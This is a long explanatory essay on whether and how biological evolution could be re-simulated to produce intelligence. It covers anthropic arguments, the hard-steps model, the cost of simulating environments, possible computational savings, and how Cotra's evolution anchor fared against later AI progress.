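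For a person who accepts SIA, almost no biological evidence could make Hard Intelligence likely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if everything else we knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, such a person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

Even under SIA, p could be well below 1. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear early in their planets' lives, and few observers would live, as we do, on a planet 4.5 billion years old. Advanced civilisations might also run computer simulations containing far more observers than ever evolved. Once there are enough civilisations to use most of the available resources for simulations, adding more hardly increases the number of observers, so SIA no longer gives much reason to prefer a higher p. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence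 could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Someone who accepts SIA could therefore still expect a rerun to need many attempts, though far fewer than 10^1000.

The main objection to SIA is that it lets us settle questions about the world with almost no evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that there are. The difficulty with SSA is that the answer can depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In God's Coin Toss, for example, if the class includes only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads goes back to one half.

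### Octopuses, crows and elephants

A person who rejects SIA can still learn something about p from the history of life, if the evidence concerns features that observers would not necessarily find on their planet. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, by the same calculation as in the room-number example under SSA.

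Intelligence in other animals, which Moravec's argument started from, is evidence of this sort. Our own ancestors had to evolve intelligence for us to be able to ask the question, but octopuses did not. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools, remember what they learn and communicate by sight. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test, which requires recognising their own reflection.

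Since evolution reached this level several times, getting from a worm to something like a crow probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But all of these animals inherited their basic equipment from the same worm, and the evolution of that worm may have been lucky. Nervous systems as we know them seem to have evolved only once in the part of the family tree that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. The worm's neurons may similarly have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible and that hardly ever evolves. A rerun that copied real neurons would include that feature automatically, but one with invented neurons might leave it out without anyone realising.

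It is also uncertain whether octopus or crow intelligence could ever have evolved into human-level intelligence. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but their methods do not extend easily to other tasks, and a crow's brain may have similar limits. The evidence is therefore much better for the step from worm to crow than for the step from crow to human. No other animal has reached human level, but this is partly because humans became the dominant tool-users, wiped out many species, and left little room for a second civilisation to arise.

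### Locks and hard steps

Evidence about the last part of the path to intelligence comes mostly from timing. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years on a planet that might support life for 10 billion, the Sun's expected lifetime. He saw no reason why the average time needed to evolve intelligence should be related to the Sun's lifetime, so it would be a coincidence if the two were close. If the average were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it was probably much longer, in which case most stars die before intelligence evolves on their planets. Intelligence evolves on the few exceptions because one or more very improbable events, now called hard steps, happen to occur in time.

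The economist Robin Hanson used lock-picking to illustrate how such steps would look to those who completed them. Imagine that people have an hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and that you hear only from those who succeed. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In Hanson's example of a success, they took roughly 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. You could tell from these times that the first two locks were easy, but not that the fifth was a hundred times harder than the third.

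This happens because a lock that takes 100 hours on average has about a 1 per cent chance of opening in any given hour, and is about as likely to open in the first minute of that hour as in the last. In the rare cases when it opens in time, its opening time is therefore spread evenly over the time available. The hard locks open at roughly equal intervals, and the time left after the last one opens is, on average, as long as the interval between one and the next.

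Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the general rule. If n hard steps have to happen in order during a habitable period of length T, then on the planets where all of them happen, step number m occurs on average at

m × T / (n + 1)

By current estimates, Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years, so humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through its habitable period. The last of n steps would fall at that point on average if n were 4.

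The same model limits how many steps there could have been. The chance that all n of them finish in the first 80 per cent of the period, given that they all finish within it, is 0.8^n. For seven steps this is 21 per cent, the figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson when they suggest that there were fewer than eight. This is weak evidence for a cutoff at eight, because an event with a 21 per cent chance is not very surprising, and the probability does not fall below 5 per cent until there are 14 steps. The evidence against hundreds of steps is much stronger, since the chance for 100 is about one in five billion.

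The estimated number of hard steps also depends on how long Earth has left. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, note that a longer future implies proportionally fewer hard steps. With 1.9 billion years remaining, near the top of recent estimates, the best fit falls from about four to between two and three. They add that even one hard step could make intelligence extremely rare, because a step can be arbitrarily improbable and still look the same in the record. Timing can therefore limit the number of hard steps but cannot give a value for p.

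A rerun's chance of producing intelligence depends mainly on how many hard steps came after the first neurons. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. If humans were the last of seven hard steps and the other six fell at random times before, the chance that any of those six came within the last 6 million years is under 1 per cent. The chance that any came within the roughly 600 million years since nervous systems appeared is 58 per cent. The timing argument is therefore easily compatible with another hard step between the first worms and the apes. The intelligence of octopuses and crows is better evidence that there was none.

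### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that perhaps nothing in our history was especially improbable. They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. One argument that these were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for that.

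One possible explanation for evolutionary steps that seem to have happened only once is that some happened several times and the evidence has disappeared. Plants and algae descend from an ancient cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of them. The other explanation is that the first success prevented later ones. Once photosynthetic bacteria had filled the oceans, a less efficient newcomer would have had little chance of competing with them. Humans may have outcompeted Neanderthals in a similar way.

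Mills and colleagues also dispute Carter's claim that nothing could have delayed us. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9 per cent of Earth's history. If the planet took that long to become suitable, humans could have appeared late without being improbable. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they propose a test. If they are right, telescopes should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets that are old enough.

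Watson, writing six months later, calls such alternatives defensible but keeps the hard steps. He accepts that Earth's slow changes matter and models them as periods when the next step cannot happen. If these delays add up to D, the average time of the last step becomes (n × T + D) / (n + 1). With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit for humans drops from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson's candidates for these steps are photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. He expects telescopes to find almost no oxygen-rich planets with life.

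Most of this dispute concerns events that a rerun could skip. A lack of oxygen can explain why no human-like animal lived a billion years ago, but not why it took 400 million years of breathable air for one to appear, and a rerun would have to simulate those years. Watson counts humans as a hard step partly because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues reply, in effect, that tool use, problem-solving and communication all exist in other species, so the human versions may differ only in degree. Signs of alien technology would be much more relevant here than an oxygen-rich planet, which would be evidence about photosynthesis rather than minds.

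### One long run or many short ones

Even if hard steps remain, the multiplier of 1/p may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a programmer starts again after each failure. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, led to a discussion of letting one run continue for longer instead.

As long as success remains unlikely, the chance of completing N hard steps in time T grows as T^N. With four steps, doubling the length of a run makes success 16 times as likely, whereas doing two separate runs only doubles the chance. One participant started from Hanson's estimates of how far apart advanced civilisations are, which suggest that a planet has about a 10^-20 chance of producing one in 10 billion years. If there are ten hard steps, a run 100 times as long would have roughly even odds. This would raise Cotra's compute estimate from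 10^41 to 10^43 FLOP, whereas relying on separate runs would raise it to 10^61. In general, lengthening the run adds about 20/N orders of magnitude to the estimate.

The timing evidence suggests fewer than ten hard steps. With four, the correction would be five orders of magnitude, for a total of 10^46 FLOP. With only one, it would be the full twenty, because a single hard step is as likely to happen in many short runs as in one long run of the same total length. A rerun that begins with neurons might face just one hard step, but its chance of success would then be higher than 10^-20, since that figure includes the improbability of everything that came before neurons. The chance for evolution as a whole could also be lower than 10^-20. The person who asked the question pointed out that in an infinite universe, intelligence could be arbitrarily rare and somebody would still be here to ask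 about it.

A programmer could also save copies of the simulated world and restart from them. Suppose three steps remain and each has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in the time allowed for it. Starting from scratch after every failure would take 1,000 runs on average. Saving a copy after each success, and returning to the latest copy after each failure, would take about 10 attempts at each step, or 30 in all. But this works only if the programmer can recognise a success. Shulman suggests that some hard steps may have come early without being noticeable, such as a layout of neurons that happened to work well at larger sizes. Two lineages of simulated worms might behave identically for millions of years even if only one had that layout.

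## What else would have to be simulated, and how much could be cut?

The estimates so far cover only the computation in brains. But brains need bodies and an environment. Evolution had these in the physical world, whereas a programmer would have to compute them. The estimates also assume that the programmer repeats everything natural selection did, although much of it had nothing to do with intelligence.

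### The missing world

Sempere objected in 2022 that Cotra's evolution anchor leaves out the environment, and compared the problem with training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the program's network. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed Sempere's post, added that counting only neurons probably saves orders of magnitude of computation, but that nobody can know which neurons should fire without computing the animal's surroundings.

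Sempere did not know how large a simulated world would have to be for intelligence to evolve, so he gave two points of comparison. The video game Minecraft runs on a home computer that does about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Simulating the whole planet could take far more, since a supercomputer built only to predict the atmosphere does 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and simulating everything below the atmosphere would need more computation still.

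Both speeds are far below the 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra allowed for brains. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the computation needed to run a computer playing Minecraft, or an older and slower atmospheric supercomputer, for a billion years. The totals were 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the game and 4 × 10^29 for the atmosphere, both over eleven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. But the game shows one player a landscape made of large cubes, and atmospheric models typically divide the air into boxes kilometres wide. Neither is detailed enough to simulate a worm looking for bacteria, so these figures are not much use for estimating how much computation an animal's surroundings would need.

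Misha Yagudin, who also reviewed the post, suggested to Sempere judging the omission of the environment by how much compute it would take to simulate. If it takes a tenth as much as the brains, the error is within the estimate's precision. If it takes the same amount, the omission is concerning. At ten times as much, the omission is a mistake, and at 10^10 times, it is a disaster.

Cotra had considered the problem and decided not to add a term for it, mainly because the AI she had in mind might not need a simulated world. A program that learns from text, code and images needs only data, which take almost no computation to supply. She also thought that some abstract mathematical environments could take little computation to run and still be rich enough to produce very capable programs. If training did require a world with complex physics or other creatures, she thought simulating the brains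 would probably still take more computation than simulating the world. Programs that played video games used roughly as much computation as the games did, and they played far from perfectly, so a bigger program could learn more from the same game.

These are reasonable arguments about training AI, though Cotra was not confident in them. They are less convincing to someone who, like Sempere, trusts the evolution anchor because evolution is known to have worked. Sempere found the anchor persuasive as an upper bound because he thought that literally rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. Nobody has seen evolution produce intelligence in a video game, so a programmer who replaces the Earth with a video game saves computation but loses that assurance.

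### Sharing out a budget

One reply to Sempere is that simulating the world might not add much to the estimate. If brains take 10^25 FLOP/s, using another 4 × 10^24 for the world would raise the total by only 40 per cent, which hardly matters in an estimate this rough. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get roughly 10^10 FLOP/s. A square ten metres on a side would get about 10^12, comparable to a good graphics card. That seems enough for fairly detailed physics, and the programmer could reduce the computation further by using a smaller planet or neglecting places where no animals live.

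The budget looks much smaller when divided among animals. The next table uses Cotra's figure for nematodes and the census figures for the other groups, and gives each group the whole budget in turn. The last column shows the compute needed to give every animal 10^11 FLOP/s, about a fifth of what Minecraft needs.

| Animals | Alive at once | Share of 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for each | FLOP/s needed to give each 10^11 |
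|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 4,000 | 10^32 |
| Soil arthropods | 10^19 | 400,000 | 10^30 |
| Fish | 3 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Wild mammals | 10^12 | 4 × 10^12 | 10^23 |

Rendering proper graphics for every worm would take seven orders of magnitude more compute than simulating the worms' brains, and would raise the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP. That increase is close to a disaster on Yagudin's scale. Rendering the same graphics only for mammals would add a negligible amount of compute.

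The compute estimate for worms is probably too high, because *Caenorhabditis elegans* has no eyes and finds its food by smell, taste and touch. It needs a patch of wet soil with the right chemicals in it, and about two million worms would share each square metre. The estimate for fish is harder to cut, because many of them hunt by sight in moving water. Giving each fish 10^11 FLOP/s would add about 300 times Cotra's whole allowance for brains.

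Dividing the planet into squares also adds computation that is easy to overlook. Animals, water and seeds cross from one square to the next, so neighbouring computers have to keep exchanging information. Even if the programmer skips an empty valley, a flood that would have started there still has to arrive downstream at the right time. Much of what matters to an animal is other animals, and the total so far includes their brains but not their bodies. In a review of Cotra's report, summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin includes bodies among the things a rerun would need, because selection depends on how a brain senses and acts on its environment. She thought the simulation could take up a significant fraction of the total computation, but gave no figure.

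The speed of light also limits how fast a rerun could go, however many computers it used. Fitting 600 million years into one year would leave under two billionths of a second for each simulated second, and light travels only about half a metre in that time. If a simulated pike and its prey were on computers further apart than this, the prey could not react within a simulated second. Neurons respond to one another within milliseconds, so each brain would have to fit into about half a millimetre of hardware. A run lasting a century would relax these limits to about 50 metres and 5 centimetres.

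### Why not copy everything?

Shulman and Bostrom argue that complete microphysical accuracy would make the computation "balloon to utterly infeasible proportions". This is their reply to a sceptic who could insist on an exact copy of nature because nobody knows which details mattered. A worm that weighs a millionth of a gram contains about 10^17 atoms, and simulations of molecules typically advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. Even if updating one atom took only one operation, simulating the worm for a second would take 10^32 FLOP, compared with 10,000 for its nervous system. Cotra's total for the whole of evolution would be enough to simulate one worm this way for about thirty years.

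The computation required would be much higher, because the program has to account for interactions between atoms. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that these interactions make the computation needed for molecular simulation grow faster than the number of atoms. They also note that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. Estimates based on the energy Earth receives, such as Erdil's 10^45 FLOP, are therefore not upper bounds on the computation needed to simulate the planet.

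Another option is to give the simulated brains robot bodies in the real world, which would avoid the need to simulate an environment. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be prohibitively expensive, even leaving aside the difficulty of building robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild. Robots of ordinary size would also have to operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

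### An estimate that nobody has managed to make

If copying everything is impossible, the useful figure is the amount of computation needed to run the simplest world that would still produce intelligence. Sempere suggested identifying that world and then calculating the figure. Ahuja and Schmidt tried this but gave up after about twenty hours. Their failure is only weak evidence that the problem is intractable, but the obstacles they ran into are real.

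They did not know how much more computation existing simulations would need if a world contained many more interacting things. They were also unsure how much detail to keep. Simulating only what human senses can detect would leave out bacteria, which greatly influenced human evolution. A smaller planet would have fewer kinds of habitat and fewer organisms, and so fewer mutations. A programmer might compensate by changing the habitats more often, but would have to guess how often. Skipping the long periods when little changed would save time, but it could miss something important that left no obvious sign.

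Ahuja and Schmidt also came to doubt that the exercise was worth doing. The evolution anchor is attractive because it refers to something that happened. An estimate for a small world with the dull parts removed would refer to what someone imagines could have been enough, and it would need its own evidence.

### Where natural selection was wasteful

One argument for cutting is that natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence, because it did not select for intelligence itself. Shulman and Bostrom note that a more intelligent animal can lose out even where intelligence is useful, because a larger brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature. A programmer could let simulated brains run without using the animal's energy, so that it got the full benefit of any improvement in thinking.

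Much of natural selection acted on traits that have little to do with thinking, such as defences against parasites. When a host evolves a better defence, its parasites evolve a way round it, and neither gains a lasting advantage. Biologists call this a Red Queen's race. A programmer could leave out both the parasites and the immune systems.

Dangerous surroundings also slowed the evolution of intelligence. If most animals in a species die in their first year, selection will hardly favour an ability to learn that helps in the third year. Slower selection for one improvement also delays later ones that build on it. In a safer simulated world, learning would be more useful, but each animal would have to be simulated for longer.

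Natural selection can also get stuck at what Shulman and Bostrom call a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse. The vertebrate eye has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and have to leave through a hole in the retina. In octopus eyes the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. Rewiring our eyes in small steps would presumably make them worse at first, and selection would reject those steps. A programmer could notice the problem and allow more experiments for a while, or set tests that get harder so gradually that some small improvement is always possible.

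They add that mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring in nature, and that evolution makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A program could record which mutations are lethal and avoid them. This would probably save less computation than it seems to, because many lethal mutations kill the embryo before it has much of a brain to simulate.

Luck would probably waste more computation. Cotra noted that natural selection often works with a very noisy signal, whereas engineers could design cleaner tests of the behaviour they want. In the standard model of population genetics, a new mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population. Usually the few animals that carry it die or fail to breed for unrelated reasons. The same mutation therefore has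 to arise about fifty times, on average, before it spreads. A programmer who could test each variant repeatedly under controlled conditions might keep it the first time, though the repeated tests would offset some of the saving.

Cotra also thought that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need. The number of worms in a field, for example, depends on how many the field can feed.

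Finally, the simulation could test each organism for only part of its life. Shulman and Bostrom think an adequate fitness function could judge an organism with far fewer operations than it would take to simulate its brain from birth to death. Testing a fruit fly for ten minutes, for example, takes 1/1,440 of the computation needed to simulate its full ten-day life. Short tests work well for instincts but badly for animals whose intelligence depends on what they learn over several years, unless the programmer can also speed up the learning.

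A simulated world designed for evolving intelligence would combine many of these savings. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the most natural environment is the best one for this. They expect better results from an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving instead of very fast reflexes or excellent eyesight.

### How much could all this save?

Shulman and Bostrom decline to give an estimate, writing that, for all anyone knows, the computation could be cut by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". This range is so wide that it leaves open whether a rerun is feasible. Simulation with their simple neuron model would take about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, or about 10^21 years on the K computer. A reduction of five orders of magnitude would leave 10^16 years, ten would leave 10^11 years, and 25 would leave less than an hour.

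The top of the range is hard to believe if the search has to test brains like ours. Dividing Shulman and Bostrom's 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds by 10^25 leaves 3 × 10^16 neuron-seconds, which one human brain uses in four days. Raising a thousand people to the age of twenty would take about 5 × 10^22 neuron-seconds, so even a search that needed only that one generation would save no more than nineteen orders of magnitude. Saving 25 orders of magnitude would require minds that need far fewer neurons than humans do, or that show their abilities almost immediately.

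Simulating a population of one million animals, each with the 70 million or so neurons of a mouse, for 600 million years would take about 10^30 neuron-seconds. That is nine or ten orders of magnitude below the census estimates for all animals. The figure allows for more neurons than our ancestors had for much of that time, since their brains were much smaller. It is unclear whether a million animals would be enough.

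Simulating a smaller population may not reduce the total computation if hard steps remain, much as shortening the runs does not. If the yearly chance of each step is proportional to the number of animals alive, a population ten times smaller needs a tenth of the computation per run but is 10^N times less likely to complete N steps. With one step left, the programmer needs ten times as many runs and saves nothing. With three steps left, each success takes a hundred times as much computation. A smaller population saves computation only if no hard steps remain, or if better tests make the remaining steps easier.

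### Fewer animals or cheaper ones

A simulation can save computation by including fewer animals, running each one for less time, or using less computation per second of its life. The table groups the main savings by these three types.

| Saving | Effect on the simulated animals |
|---|---|
| Smaller populations | Removes animals |
| Leaving out parasites and disease | Removes the parasites, and perhaps generations of hosts |
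| Keeping useful mutations that luck would lose | Removes animals, because fewer births go into each improvement |
| Avoiding lethal mutations | Removes animals, mostly very young ones |
| Escaping local optima; skipping quiet periods | Removes generations |
| Safer surroundings | May remove generations, but each animal runs for longer |
| Tests shorter than a lifetime | Keeps the animals but runs each for less time |
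| Simpler neuron models | Keeps the animals and makes each second cheaper |
| Coarser or more abstract surroundings | Keeps the animals and makes each second cheaper |

Most of the inefficiencies that Shulman and Bostrom list concern the search itself, so avoiding them reduces the number of animals or how long they run. Simplifying the neurons or the environment does neither. The FLOP total is therefore a poor guide to how many animals a rerun contains. Replacing the Hodgkin-Huxley model with the simple one cuts the computation by about three orders of magnitude without removing any animals, and simulating a thousandth as many animals cuts it by the same amount.

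## Is anyone likely to run one?

Nobody now has enough computing power to rerun evolution, and the reason that first drew attention to the idea, building AI, has become much weaker since 2020. Most of the other reasons would apply only to people or machines that don't exist yet.

### Computers today

The largest computations carried out for a single purpose are probably the training runs of AI models, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its output. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released that model in July 2025. Companies rarely publish their figures, so larger runs may exist. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates one 2026 model at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and guesses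 that it is Mythos 5, from the AI company Anthropic. This is one forum writer's estimate, so it deserves less trust than Epoch's.

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 run and about 80 trillion times the larger one, so the gap is about fourteen orders of magnitude whichever figure is right. For the 10^48 FLOP estimate, which uses a much more detailed model of each neuron, the gap is about twenty-one orders of magnitude.

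Pooling all the world's AI chips would not help much. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that in January 2026 their combined power exceeded that of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 15 million of them would do about 1.5 × 10^22. Working on nothing else, they would need around 200 billion years to reach 10^41 FLOP, about fifteen times the age of the universe.

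Epoch estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If that continued, someone would train a model with 10^41 FLOP in about 2046, and with 10^48 about ten years later. But energy would run short first. The world's AI chips draw a little over 10 gigawatts and perform about 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 7 × 10^28 joules, roughly what Earth gets from the Sun in 12,000 years.

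Chips will improve, but physics limits how far. At room temperature, and with the 100 to 1,000 bit erasures per FLOP that Erdil assumed, Landauer's limit puts the minimum for 10^41 FLOP at 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 joules. The world now uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so even a perfectly efficient computer would consume between 50 and 500 years' worth. (Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less, but nobody has built one that could do work like this.)

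The trend may also stop for commercial reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

### A machine around the Sun

Someone who wanted far more energy would have to leave Earth to get it. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, over two billion times what reaches Earth. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors, an arrangement now called a Dyson swarm. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg planned how to build one in their 2013 paper *Eternity in Six Hours*. Machines would mine Mercury, and each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so the work would keep speeding up. They calculated that taking the planet apart would take 31 years.

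If a computer powered by the Sun's whole output ran at 10^42 FLOP/s, it would perform 10^48 FLOP in about twelve days. The unrounded total for 500 million years, 1.6 × 10^48 FLOP, would take nearly three weeks, and a million reruns at that total would take about 50,000 years. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take a tenth of a second.

The most important assumption is that someone captures the Sun's output. With only the sunlight that reaches Earth, equally efficient computers would need about 110 million years for one run.

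The efficiency of the computers matters less. Getting 10^42 FLOP/s from the Sun requires 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, about 1,700 times what today's AI chips manage. With today's chips, the run would take around 90 years instead of three weeks. If only a third of the energy became useful power, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, it would take three times as long. A civilisation that had dismantled Mercury could probably tolerate those waits.

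The total of 10^48 FLOP covers only neurons, and a more detailed run could be impossible. Tracking every atom would take at least 10^32 FLOP per second of a worm's life, or about 10^69 FLOP for all the nematodes in 500 million years. The Sun would die before the machine had done a billionth of that work.

The three-week figure also doesn't account for the speed of light, which limits how fast a single connected world can run. Light takes over six minutes to cross a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and in that time a three-week run would simulate more than 100,000 years. It would be better to run many worlds side by side, each much more slowly. With the same amount of computation per day, the machine could complete about 200,000 of them in 10,000 years.

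### The motive of building AI

Cotra's evolution anchor is the best-known use of an estimate of evolution's computation, but she was not proposing to simulate any animals. It was one of her six possible answers to how much computation training transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020, each weighted by how plausible she thought it was. The table follows Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report.

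| Possible answer | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation done by one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Training a network with a human brain's processing power (three versions) | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
| The same, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Computation done by all nervous systems in evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
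| More than any of these | none | 10% |

Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford each amount. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blogger's 2022 guide to the report. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. She capped spending on one training run at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. If that came to a trillion dollars, it would buy 10^35 FLOP at the lowest price, a millionth of the evolution anchor.

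Cotra's forecast relies on better algorithms to close the rest of the gap. This makes sense when the goal is AI, because an algorithm that achieves the same result with a millionth of the computation is just as good. But such an algorithm would skip almost everything the animals' brains did. Even if all of Cotra's central assumptions about prices and spending had held, nobody could have afforded a literal rerun this century.

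The anchor mainly served as an upper bound. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, called it very conservative in his summary *Forecasting transformative AI*, because machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. Even so, it gave about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100. Karnofsky used it to answer people who think that human brains reason in ways no current AI method could match. He argued that a rerun of natural selection ought to reproduce whatever is special about human reasoning.

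That reply works only for a literal rerun of evolution, and only if intelligence doesn't depend on improbable steps. But the forecast was about training a network with 10^41 FLOP, adjusted for better algorithms. A sceptic could accept that evolution would produce human reasoning again and still doubt that training a very large language model would produce it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected the whole method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought counting the brain's operations was no better, because computers and brains use them so differently. He also expected new methods to make the old calculations irrelevant. If the current approach were not going to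 succeed until the 2050s, he thought, people would probably find a better one first.

Later events have supported some of this. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, attributes the error mostly to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the measured rate for leading AI models was about 200 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 14, and the second by a factor of about 59,000.

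Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed that the computation needed for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three years, because nobody could yet train such a system and measure improvements directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

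With hardware and spending included, the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Cotra's model and a 2023 update of it by Tom Davidson had both expected about 3.6. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version in 2025, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. (The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, apparently by mistake, since the same blog had correctly reported 10^41 in 2022.)

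According to Astral Codex Ten, the shift to a new method had not happened by 2026. Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s, but the main reason so far has been faster progress with the existing method.

That progress did not involve replaying evolution. A language model starts by learning to predict text, nearly all of it written by people, so it learns from what evolved minds have already produced. A company that can improve its models this way has no reason to use 200 trillion times as much computation simulating worms.

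The motive could return if progress stopped and nobody could find out what was missing. Even then, a company would have a strong incentive to try a reduced simulation, for instance with smaller populations and shorter tests, before paying for a faithful rerun. AI researchers still use evolutionary algorithms, but on candidates that take less computation to test. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, and an automatic test decides which programs to keep. A bad program wastes only the time it takes to run.

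### Studying evolution itself

A biologist might want a rerun for its own sake. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if the history of life were replayed, and he suspected that nothing like humans would appear. Repeated simulations could settle this in a way that one planet's history cannot, but an estimate of how often humanlike life evolves would need a hundred times as many runs to become ten times as precise. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, suggested in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that future scientists might simulate large numbers of organisms that never existed to explore what kinds of minds are possible.

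The evolutionary simulations that research groups run now are tiny by comparison. For their 2021 paper *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford began with 576 random simulated bodies, each made of jointed limbs attached to a round head. Each body practiced moving around for 5 million steps. The bodies then competed in groups of four, and the winner of each group left a mutated copy. A full run trained about 4,000 bodies. Over the generations, the bodies became better at learning and picked up skills earlier in training than their ancestors had.

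An organism-second is one animal, simulated or alive, for one second. Even if each step of practice counted as a second, one of these runs would contain 2 × 10^10 organism-seconds. Cotra's nematodes come to 10^37 organism-seconds, about 27 orders of magnitude more.

In their 2025 paper *What if Eye...? Computationally Recreating Vision Evolution*, Kushagra Tiwary and colleagues simulated animals whose eyes and small neural networks evolved together. Animals that had to find their way through a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, somewhat like an insect's compound eye. Animals that had to tell objects apart evolved sharp, camera-like eyes. Lenses evolved because they let an eye collect more light without blurring the image.

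This experiment answered its question without an ocean, parasites or a food chain. Most scientific questions can probably be answered without them too, and a researcher with a limited budget will leave out whatever is unnecessary. Questions about how cooperation or tool use evolves are harder to isolate, because they depend on what other animals do and how their brains work. They are a better reason for a large, detailed rerun, but only for someone to whom computation is almost free.

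### Simulating ancestors

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* considers a different project, in which a much more advanced civilisation simulates its own ancestors in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours survive to reach that stage, almost none that reach it want to run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

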